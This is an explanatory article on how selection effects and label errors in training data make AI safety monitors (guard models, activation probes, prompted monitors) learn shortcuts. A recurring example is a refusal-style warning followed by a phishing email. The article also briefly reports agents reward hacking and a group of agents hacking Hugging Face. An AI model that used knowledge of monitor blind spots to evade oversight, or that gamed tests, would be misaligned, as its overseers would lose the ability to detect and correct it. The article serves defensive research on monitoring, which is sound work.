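# Selection Effects in the Behavior Labels Used to Train Safety Classifiers

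## How training labels for safety classifiers are made

A safety classifier, also called a monitor or detector, is a program that scores a request, a reply or the record of an AI agent's work for misbehavior, such as helping with a cyberattack, cheating on a programming test or lying. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers to block replies and to pick out conversations for staff to review. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim as catching mistakes and unauthorised actions, then triggering automated safeguards or human review.

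Developers train a classifier on examples that carry a behavior label, a yes-or-no tag for whether the example shows the misbehavior. Someone has to find or produce those examples, discard some and label the rest. The classifier then learns whatever distinguishes the examples labeled yes from those labeled no. Ideally that is the misbehavior, but it can also be an artifact of how the examples were collected and selected. A classifier that relies on such artifacts will fail on conversations from other sources.

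### Guard models, activation probes and prompted monitors

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow task, to label text as safe or unsafe. It reads the user's request, the main model's reply, or both, and can stop a request before it reaches the main model or a reply before it reaches the user. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built one at Nvidia by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset of 34,248 samples, minus a portion they kept for testing.

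An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Because the model already produces these numbers, a probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for running probes, has "inline" probes that can cut off a reply partway through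 and asynchronous ones that only observe.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, which reads a conversation and reports whether it contains the misbehavior. This prompted monitor needs no labeled examples for training, though developers still use them to choose its threshold and test it. It is expensive because a second large model has to read everything. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI systems review about 1,300 agent transcripts after a group of OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR's analyses used roughly $400,000 of AI services.

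Deployed systems tend to combine a classifier that takes little compute, such as an activation probe, with a larger model that takes more. Kramár and colleagues ran a probe on every request and passed only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together the two made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders above them. In a system like Kramár and colleagues', the larger model doesn't review requests that the probe scores as clearly harmless, so it can't catch harmful requests that the probe misses because of flawed training labels.

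### Why developers assemble the data by hand

Having experts label a random sample of real conversations would yield almost no positives in most settings. Even when users ask for something harmful, current models mostly decline. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompt and reply from seven models, and at least 93% of the replies to prompts labeled malicious were safe. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and drew eight replies to each from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The model complied at least once on only 60 of the requests. Harmful requests are also far rarer in ordinary traffic than in such benchmarks. If, for illustration, one conversation in 10,000 contained harmful help, a team would have to read ten million to find a thousand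 examples.

Some of these behaviors are common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking, where an agent games the test instead of doing the task, in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. The problem in such cases is the amount of text to review. Agent transcripts can run to millions of tokens, and Goodfire points to an investigation at Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts, which is too many for people to read.

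Experts would also disagree about many of the conversations they did read. A network's owner and an attacker may use the same words to ask for a scan for weak points. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about 74% of the time. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, took their labels from a judge model, a language model prompted to assign behavior labels. They then manually reviewed passages in harmful conversations where their probe had flagged harm but the judge had not. Many of these apparent false alarms did seem to contain harmful content, which suggests the judge had missed it. The published scores still count them as errors by the probe.

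### One transcript from source to test set

In a hypothetical transcript, a user says their company is running a security drill and asks for an email, supposedly from payroll, that will get staff to type in their passwords. The model gives a two-sentence warning about deceiving people, then writes a convincing email that is ready to send. If the developer's policy forbids ready-to-send phishing emails whatever the stated purpose, the correct label for the reply is "harmful".

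Developers first choose where to get requests. Ghosh and colleagues drew on four public collections, one of them a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. Alfano and colleagues trained on 52,387 conversations, of which 27,994 came from deployment, 17,212 from their own automated attacks and 7,181 from vendors. Kramár and colleagues had security experts curate hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The payroll request looks like office work, so a developer who takes harmful examples from jailbreak collections and harmless ones from everyday traffic will either never come across it or label it harmless without reading it.

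Each request needs a reply, and it matters which model writes that reply. On-policy data are text that the monitored model itself produced. Off-policy data come from people, scripts or other models. Ghosh and colleagues got their replies from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an older open model that went along with many harmful requests. Newer models refuse more often, so the team also instructed Gemma-2-27B to write refusals, 5,200 in all. These replies are off-policy for any other model that the classifier might monitor. Alfano and colleagues run recorded conversations through Reflection AI's Beam model and train their probe on Beam's activations. Other models produced some of those conversations, so the data mix on-policy and off-policy text.

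Eliciting misbehavior often takes persistence. Alfano and colleagues' attacking agent can send messages, change what a tool returns to the target model, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Each saved transcript follows a single path and omits the abandoned branches. The payroll transcript could be lost at this stage if a more cautious model refused outright, or if an attacking agent rewound past the half-hearted warning to try for a clearer success.

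The next step is filtering. For the guard model in *DT-Guard* (2026), filtering and balancing reduced 1,918,565 raw samples to about 812,000. In the pipeline of *SURE* (2026), crowdworkers first discard replies too poor to assess for safety, such as those that are off topic or contain spelling errors. A misspelled company name might be enough to get the payroll email discarded. Other filters search for useful cases. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose high-value data for safety evaluation. A search tuned to openly hostile wording would miss a polite request about a drill. Transcripts that are filtered out never get labeled.

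A rule, a judge model or a person labels the surviving examples. Rules take little effort to apply because they rely on a proxy label, something easier to observe than the behavior itself. One possible rule gives every reply the label of its prompt. It would label the payroll email correctly if someone had tagged the request as harmful, but given the 93% figure above, it would mislabel most other replies to harmful prompts. Another rule might treat any reply that opens with a warning as a refusal, and therefore as safe, which would mislabel the payroll email.

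Labeling rules can also preserve earlier mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, reused the safe and unsafe labels of an existing dataset, WildGuardTrain, unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then assigned a harm category to each unsafe sample, while safe samples were labeled "benign" by default. If the payroll transcript had arrived mislabeled as safe, no model or person would have looked at it again. A label's origin can also become unclear when it is reused. *GLiGuard* calls the WildGuardTrain labels human-annotated, but Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists that training set as not human-labeled.

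Judge models vary a lot in how finely they divide the text they label. Alfano and colleagues' judge splits a conversation into chunks, one for each request, action or explanation, and answers a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk. It could label the warning harmless and the email harmful. A judge that gives one verdict on the whole reply might label it all harmless because of the warning. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a finer method, used for a guard model that works token by token. To find where a reply turns unsafe, the developers have a model continue the text from each point and check how often the continuations are unsafe. They also ask a judge whether the text up to that point is unsafe. A point counts as unsafe only if both tests agree that it is, and everything after it gets the label of the whole sample.

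Ghosh and colleagues used a team of 12 human annotators, with at least three annotations per item. The annotators gave one label to the whole dialogue, so an "unsafe" label could refer to the prompt alone. Their majority vote sets the label for both the dialogue and the prompt. If the vote is "safe", the reply is also labeled safe. If it is "unsafe", three language models read the reply and vote on its label.

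Suppose two annotators label the payroll dialogue unsafe and the third believes the story about the drill. The dialogue then goes to the three models. If two of them misclassify the opening warning as a refusal, a working phishing email enters the training set as a safe reply. If two annotators had believed the story, the email would have received the same label without any model checking it.

In Alfano and colleagues' method, the judge follows more than one branch of the questions when it is uncertain, and a chunk gets a label only if all the possible outcomes agree. Unlabeled chunks stay in the conversation as context but are left out of training and the test score. The payroll email could therefore drop out of the evaluation because it is hard, and the score would describe the clearer cases. *DT-Guard* instead uses a third label, "borderline", which covers 5.5% of its final data, and Qwen3Guard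 has a similar label, "controversial".

The last step is to divide the samples into training and test sets. Ghosh and colleagues held back 1,984 samples for testing by stratified sampling, which keeps the mix of sample types similar in both sets. This is sound practice for many purposes, but it means the test set shares the training set's sources, reply models and labeling rules. If an attacking agent produced a dozen variants of the payroll email, a random split would also put some in each set, and the classifier could pass the test by recognizing them. Alfano and colleagues keep related conversations in the same set for this reason. Kramár and colleagues made every test set differ in kind from the training data. For example, their short harmless training examples came from one Google service, while those for testing came from another and were all coding requests.

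### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Most classifiers score each example and flag those above a threshold the developer picks. Suppose a test set has four harmful examples, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags three of the four harmful examples, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 50%.

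AUROC (some papers write AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the threshold. The nine examples make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the harmful example scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

When misbehavior is rare, the false-positive rate has to be very low. Among 100,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful, a classifier with 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate makes 75 correct flags and 999 false ones. Developers therefore set a strict threshold, at which even a classifier with a high AUROC can miss many harmful conversations. Alfano and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.962 on a set of single cybersecurity requests, but it caught only 67.6% of the harmful ones at their stricter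 setting. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts and then tested it on indirectly worded harmful requests. A linear probe with an AUROC of 0.91 flagged 43% of these requests, and only 21% of the ones that the model would answer.

All of these numbers are calculated by treating the labels as correct, and they describe only the examples that made it into the test set. For example, *Safe Transformer* (2026) trained its classifier on 18,000 safe prompts, all from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of general instructions, and 18,000 unsafe prompts, all from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The classifier clearly separated the two groups on held-out prompts, with average scores of about 17 for the safe ones and −14 for the unsafe ones. The paper takes this as confirmation that the classifier had learned to recognize prompt safety. It may have, but a classifier that had only learned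 to tell the two collections apart would have done just as well on this test. The same problem applies to any safety classifier whose test data were produced in the same way as its training data, because a high score may not show that it learned the behavior.

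## How selection changes what a classifier learns

Researchers in other fields met this problem earlier, in hospital records, wage surveys and bail decisions. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, define selection bias as the preferential exclusion of units from a sample, and warn that researchers can rarely detect it. A short piece of algebra shows which kinds of selection cause a classifier to learn a false rule and which do almost no damage.

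### The selection formula

Let B be 1 if a reply shows the misbehavior and 0 if it doesn't. Let x be what the classifier receives, such as the text or a set of activations, and let S be 1 if the reply stays in the data. The developer wants P(B=1 | x), the probability that a reply with features x shows the misbehavior. Training on the kept replies, even with perfect labels, estimates P(B=1 | x, S=1), the same probability among kept replies only.

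Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(B=1 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | x, B=1) × P(B=1 | x) / P(S=1 | x)

The same equation holds with B=0 in place of B=1. Dividing one by the other cancels P(S=1 | x) and leaves the odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so taking logarithms gives a sum:

logit P(B=1 | x, S=1) = logit P(B=1 | x) + log [ P(S=1 | x, B=1) / P(S=1 | x, B=0) ]

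*Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) uses this identity to shrink datasets in which one class is rare. The identity's last term contains the whole effect of selection. It compares how often the pipeline keeps harmful and harmless replies that have the same features x.

Suppose one in five replies of some kind is harmful, so the odds of harm are 1 to 4. If the developer keeps 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones, the ratio of the two rates is 3. The odds in the data are therefore three times as high, at 3 to 4, and the apparent probability of harm rises from 20% to about 43%.

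### Selection by label, by input or by both

If a team keeps every harmful conversation and one in 1,000 harmless ones, the ratio is 1,000 whatever x is. This adds about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, to every score. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, and the team can undo the change by subtracting 6.9 or moving the threshold. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) treat this kind of selection as a change in prevalence and note that it can be a side effect of balancing the classes for training.

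A constant ratio is this harmless only if the classifier can represent the true odds. Fithian and Hastie give a made-up example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. Their logistic regression, which scores people by a weighted sum, has no term for the combination of oatmeal and family history, so it estimates a single effect of oatmeal for everyone. When fitted to the whole population, it gives oatmeal a weight of 1.4, which means roughly four times the odds of disease. When fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it gives oatmeal a weight of −0.83, which makes oatmeal appear protective. Balancing the sample raises everyone's apparent risk, which gives the large group without a family history much more influence on the fit. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so rebalancing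 its training data could change which activations it relies on.

Selection can also depend on x alone. Harmful and harmless replies with the same features are then equally likely to be kept, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The crowdworkers in *SURE* who discard misspelled replies roughly follow this rule. It doesn't change the odds for the replies that remain, but the classifier trains on no misspelled examples, so it has to extrapolate to score a misspelled phishing email. Castro and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy results doesn't represent skin lesions in general. They caution that a model isn't guaranteed to perform well on kinds of variation missing from its training data.

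The filter leaves the odds unchanged only if x includes everything the filter used. Suppose reviewers discard conversations based partly on the user's account history, while the classifier reads only the text. The history may help distinguish a network's owner from an attacker who asks for the same scan. If it does, the reviewers will keep harmful and harmless requests with identical text at different rates, which distorts the odds even if they never saw a behavior label.

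The damage is worst when the ratio varies with x. Selection then adds different amounts to the scores of different kinds of reply, and the classifier learns to use any feature that affects the ratio as evidence about harm. Such a feature is called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but isn't the behavior itself, so it fails to predict the behavior in other data.

Epidemiologists call one version of this Berkson's paradox. Berkson's 1946 paper, *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, discussed the relation between gallbladder disease and diabetes among patients at a clinic. *Admission rate bias*, in the Catalog of Bias, explains that both illnesses affected who attended the clinic, which distorted the association between them. In 1979 David Sackett tested for the effect using interviews with random samples of the general population.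 Respiratory and locomotor disease were almost unrelated in those samples, with relative odds of 1.06. Among the people in the samples who had recently been in hospital, the relative odds were 4.06.

The same thing can happen to conversations. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful and 500 contain the word "exploit", and that the word is equally common in harmful and harmless conversations, so five harmful conversations contain it. User reports bring all 100 harmful conversations into the dataset, and a keyword search brings in all 500 with the word, for a total of 595. Only 1% of the conversations with "exploit" are harmful, while all 95 without it are. In this dataset, the word is strong evidence that a conversation is harmless, even though it was unrelated to harm in the original traffic.

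Harmless examples serve as the comparison group in a safety dataset, and the choice of them can even reverse an association. The Catalog of Bias describes research by Krumkamp and colleagues (2016) on whether malaria makes children more likely to get salmonella infections. When they compared children who had salmonella infections with uninfected children, the odds ratio was 0.4, as if malaria protected against salmonella. The odds ratio was 1.9 when the comparison group was children with a different bacterial infection.

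Economics offers a related explanation of why selection can make irrelevant features appear to matter. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, treats selection bias as an ordinary modeling mistake, like omitting a needed variable from an equation. Surveys, for example, have wages only for women with jobs. If having children affects whether a woman takes a job but not what employers would pay her, children can still appear to affect wages in the survey. In a safety dataset, the omitted variable is the log ratio in the selection formula. Training data rarely record why each example was kept, so training assigns the effect of selection to whatever features correlate with that ratio.

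### A thousand replies with one group removed

Suppose a developer has collected 1,000 replies, and that a quarter of the harmful ones contain refusal wording:

| | With refusal wording | Without refusal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless | 400 | 200 |

Like the payroll email, the 100 replies in the top left contain a warning or an apology followed by something harmful. Refusal wording is legitimate evidence in this collection because 20% of the replies that contain it are harmful, compared with 60% of the others. A good classifier could give the wording some weight, as long as it also used the rest of the reply.

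Now a filter removes the 100 mixed cases, perhaps because labelers disagreed about them. None of the 400 remaining replies with refusal wording is harmful, so the probability of harm given refusal wording falls from 20% to 0%. For the other replies, the probability of harm is still 60%. In the selection formula, the ratio for replies with refusal wording is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so no other evidence could outweigh it.

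A classifier that learns this will pass every reply with refusal wording. Even if it makes no mistakes on the other replies, it will catch only 300 of the 400 harmful replies in the original collection.

A classifier could instead ignore the wording, detect the harmful content itself, and also get all 900 remaining replies right. Both rules fit the training data, so which one a classifier learns depends on the model and on which features it picks up most easily. An apology in the first sentence is presumably easier to pick up than the difference between a usable phishing email and a description of one. Refusals are also common in the data, partly because developers add them as examples of safe replies.

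How the formula applies here depends on what x represents. If x is the full text and the policy is clear, each text is either harmful or harmless, and selection cannot change that. Removing the mixed cases then leaves a region without data, but a classifier could still generalize to it correctly. If the classifier instead relies on a coarser feature, such as whether refusal wording is present, harmful and harmless replies share the same x and the ratio varies. Calculating with the coarser x gives the size of the error when the classifier fails to generalize.

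Filters are rarely that thorough. If this one removed 80 of the 100 mixed cases, the ratio would be 0.2, and the odds of harm given refusal wording would drop from 1:4 to 1:20, a probability of just under 5%. Of the 920 remaining replies, 20 would be counterexamples, and the classifier could misclassify all of them and still be about 98% accurate.

### Why a test set from the same pipeline misses the fault

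Suppose the developer sets aside a random fifth of the 900 filtered replies for testing. The classifier that passes anything with refusal wording and the one that detects harmful content both get perfect scores, because the test set has no harmful replies with refusal wording. A larger test set doesn't help if its replies went through the same filter. The partial filter lets through some harmful replies with refusal wording, but too few to show how often the shortcut fails. The classifier with the shortcut would miss 20 of 320 harmful replies, for a recall of about 94%, compared with 75% on the unfiltered replies.

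*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes this as a general weakness of machine learning. In its simplest demonstration, a small network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing on pictures with a different one, because it learned the positions instead of the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, since the moons are smaller. Accuracy on test pictures from the same distribution as the training pictures can't show which of these rules the network uses. Finding out requires test data that differ systematically from the training data.

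Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there, but it had learned little about pneumonia itself. They are also skeptical that larger datasets will solve the problem, because systematic biases persist in very large and varied ones. This fits the selection formula, which doesn't include the size of the dataset.

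### Errors in the labels

Labeling errors need a separate formula. Let L be the recorded label. Let a(x) be the labeler's false-positive rate, the probability that a harmless reply with features x gets the label "harmful", and let b(x) be the false-negative rate, the probability that a harmful reply with features x gets the label "harmless". Both rates refer to the examples that stayed in the data.

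A reply can receive the label "harmful" in two ways. It may be harmful and the labeler catches it, which has probability (1 − b(x)) × P(B=1 | x, S=1). Or it may be harmless and the labeler gets it wrong, which has probability a(x) × (1 − P(B=1 | x, S=1)). Adding the two and rearranging gives:

P(L=1 | x, S=1) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) × P(B=1 | x, S=1)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this result and works out when a classifier can still learn from the faulty labels. The paper assumes that the two error rates add up to less than 1 for every x. If they add up to exactly 1 for some kind of reply, the labels on those replies contain no information about the behavior.

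Labeling errors do limited damage to a classifier when their rates depend only on the true label. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%, a kind of reply that is never harmful has a 5% chance of being labeled "harmful", and a kind that is always harmful has an 80% chance. Kinds that are sometimes harmful fall between these figures and stay ranked by how often they are harmful, so the developer mainly has to adjust the classifier's threshold. But *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) argues that errors in real data should depend on the particular example as well as on its true label.

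In that case the classifier learns the errors as if they were correct labels. Suppose that nobody removes any of the 1,000 replies in the earlier example, and that a judge model labels 90 of the 100 mixed replies harmless because of their opening warnings but makes no other mistakes. For replies with refusal wording, a is 0 and b is 0.9, so the share labeled "harmful" is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. A classifier trained on these labels will learn that 2% of such replies are harmful. More data from the same judge will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it.

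Mislabeling replies that apologize and then include harmful content is arguably worse than deleting them. A classifier trained without these replies may still recognize the harmful content, because similar content appears elsewhere in its training data. But if the replies are mislabeled, the classifier misses more of them the better it fits that data.

The test labels would be wrong too. Suppose the developer uses the judge's labels for all 1,000 replies to compare a perfect classifier with one that passes every reply containing refusal wording. The perfect classifier flags 90 replies that the judge called harmless, so its apparent false-positive rate is 13%. The flawed classifier has an apparent false-positive rate of zero and an apparent recall of 97%. A developer who needs few false alarms would choose the flawed one. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale when Alfano and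 colleagues' judge missed harmful passages that their probe had flagged.

Menon and colleagues show that if the two error rates are equal for each x and below one half, the best yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 50% is the same as with correct labels, even if the error rate varies from one kind of reply to another. A true probability of 50% stays at 50% no matter how many labels flip, as long as they flip equally often in both directions.

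Label errors shift every threshold except 50%, and safety classifiers generally need a different threshold. When both error rates equal f(x), a true threshold of t corresponds to a threshold of t + f(x) × (1 − 2t) on the recorded labels. If a developer wants to flag only replies that are at least 90% likely to be harmful, the correct threshold is 86% for kinds of reply with a 5% error rate and 66% for kinds with a 30% error rate. A developer who uses 86% for everything will flag nothing in the second group, because even a certainly harmful reply there has only a 70% chance of being labeled "harmful".

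Menon and colleagues also prove that the ranking, and with it the AUROC, can be preserved if errors are most common where the true answer is least certain, subject to a further condition on how the two error rates differ. Human annotators who make mistakes mainly on hard cases might come close to this. A judge that relies on refusal wording does not, because it will make the same mistake even on a blatant phishing email. These results also assume plenty of data and a classifier flexible enough to fit any pattern, which a linear probe is not.

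### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

In deployment, an existing classifier often determines which conversations people review and therefore which get a reliable label. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. In medicine, it arises when doctors give everyone an inexpensive screening test but order the definitive test mostly for patients who screen positive.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 of the 75 have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among the patients who have biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cases (91% recall) and gives false alarms for 25 of 60 healthy people (42%).

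Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed the standard correction, which uses biopsied patients to represent unbiopsied patients with the same scan result (a simple form of inverse-probability weighting). If 50 of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans had the disease, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans would have it. If 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had it, then 50 of all 400 with normal scans would. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the corrected false-positive rate is about 9%. Before the correction, the scan looked sensitive but prone to false alarms, when it actually missed many cases and raised few false alarms. A safety team would make the same mistake if it reviewed mostly what its monitor flags and then measured the monitor on the reviewed conversations.

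*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) explains that the correction depends on a strong assumption: the chance of a biopsy may depend on the test results but not directly on whether the patient has the disease. The paper repeats a recommendation to biopsy a random share of the people who screen negative. Not doing so can leave very little evidence about them. In the team's own prostate cancer study, only one of the 221 men with three negative screening tests had a biopsy, and he had it because a computer system had spotted a lesion. Begg and Greenes's method would have to estimate the disease rate among the other 220 from his result alone.

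Random checks don't fully solve the problem when positives are rare. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases instead of five, Cronin and Vickers's corrected recall would have been 77% instead of 57%. With one case it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. In their simulations of 5,000 patients with a true AUROC of 0.75 and biopsies for 10%, the corrected estimates were about right on average, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. Safety teams would often be looking for even rarer cases. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random review of 1,000 will find no harmful ones about nine times in ten, and the corrected recall will then be 100%.

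Sometimes the earlier decision prevents the outcome from happening at all. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) discusses bail hearings, where the court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have failed to appear if released. Judges may also respond to things that aren't in the record, so released and jailed defendants can differ even when their files look the same. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decision system it is meant to improve.

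A guard model that blocks requests before they reach the main model creates the same gap. The main model never answers those requests, so there are no replies to label, and a new classifier trained on the existing replies gets no examples from the kinds of request the guard model always blocked. Unlike courts, developers can run a sample of the blocked requests through the main model in a closed test environment and label its replies.

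Without such a test, standard adjustments for sample selection may not work. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why they often fail with selective labels, even when the decision-makers had no hidden information. The paper proposes to fill in the missing labels with the experts' judgment where they consistently decide the same way, if there is reason to think that the consistency comes from expertise. For a safety classifier, this would mean labeling requests "harmful" because the previous guard model always blocked them. If that model blocked them because of a shortcut, the new classifier would learn the same shortcut.

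## Harmful and harmless examples taken from different datasets

A quick way to build a training set is to download a collection of attacks and label it all harmful, then download ordinary chat or email and label it all harmless. Each example's label then depends entirely on its source, so any feature that identifies the source, such as a typical length, a fixed opening sentence or an email layout, also predicts the label. In the selection formula, the ratio for the harmless source's style is zero because the pipeline keeps no harmful text in that style.

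Taking harmful and harmless examples from different datasets is still common. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text a model will process. It takes most of its attacks from three prompt-injection datasets and a set of templates, and its harmless prompts mainly from general instruction collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. It keeps the labels that came with each source. *SALLIE* (2026) trains a detector on about 20,000 malicious examples from public attack benchmarks and 45,000 harmless ones that include ordinary instructions and questions about images.

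*Safe Transformer*'s two sources were easy to tell apart, and many public datasets contain similar clues. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, on 14 public safety datasets, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on every one. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a classifier understands what a request is for. The result alone doesn't prove that classifiers use a shortcut, because people asking for malware and people asking for recipes do use different words.

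### The leave-one-dataset-out test

A leave-one-dataset-out test trains a classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, along with harmless instructions and email. Fomin merged two password datasets, leaving 17 for the test. Six were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six were mixed.

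The usual alternative is cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts, trains a classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. A linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. For three other models, the AUROC fell by 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

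Some of the fall may be due to how Fomin combined the results. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin got the 0.912 by ranking the scores for all the left-out datasets together, even though each dataset's scores came from a different classifier. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, which suggests that the scores weren't on a common scale.

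Accuracy on single datasets avoids the pooling problem, though it still depends on a fixed threshold. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow this comparison:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
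| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small differences for SafeGuard and Deepset may mean little. Accuracy on the other four datasets fell by 17 to 25 points. Results also varied by model in ways that would be hard to predict. With InjecAgent left out, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

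To test whether the activations reveal the source, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. Using the raw activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive on any given text and each ideally matching one concept.

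A classifier could have this information and not use it. Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight depends on particular datasets. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The coefficient retention of the feature is the lowest ratio of the two over all the datasets:

r_j = min_i [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ]

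For example, suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. If leaving out one dataset at a time usually gives a weight of about 1.9, but leaving out one particular dataset gives 0.4, the feature's retention is 0.2. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so a simple count would have made them look like good evidence of an attack.

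Datasets with only one kind of label make such shortcuts easy, but mixed datasets allow them too. On five mixed datasets, performance was on average 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. This average excludes BIPIA, which is nominally mixed but 95% malicious, and including it raises the average to 41.1 points. A mixed dataset can have its own conventions for each label, for instance if its creators wrote the attacks from one set of templates and the harmless prompts from another.

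Fomin also tried seven repairs. Two reweighted the datasets by size, one balanced the categories of attack, and one balanced harmful and harmless examples. None of these four raised overall accuracy. Domain-adversarial training, which pushes a classifier to form internal representations that don't reveal which dataset an example came from, raised it by 0.4 points, though accuracy on individual datasets changed a lot. Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma raised it by 0.7 points. Fomin didn't tune these methods exhaustively, so a better version of one might do more.

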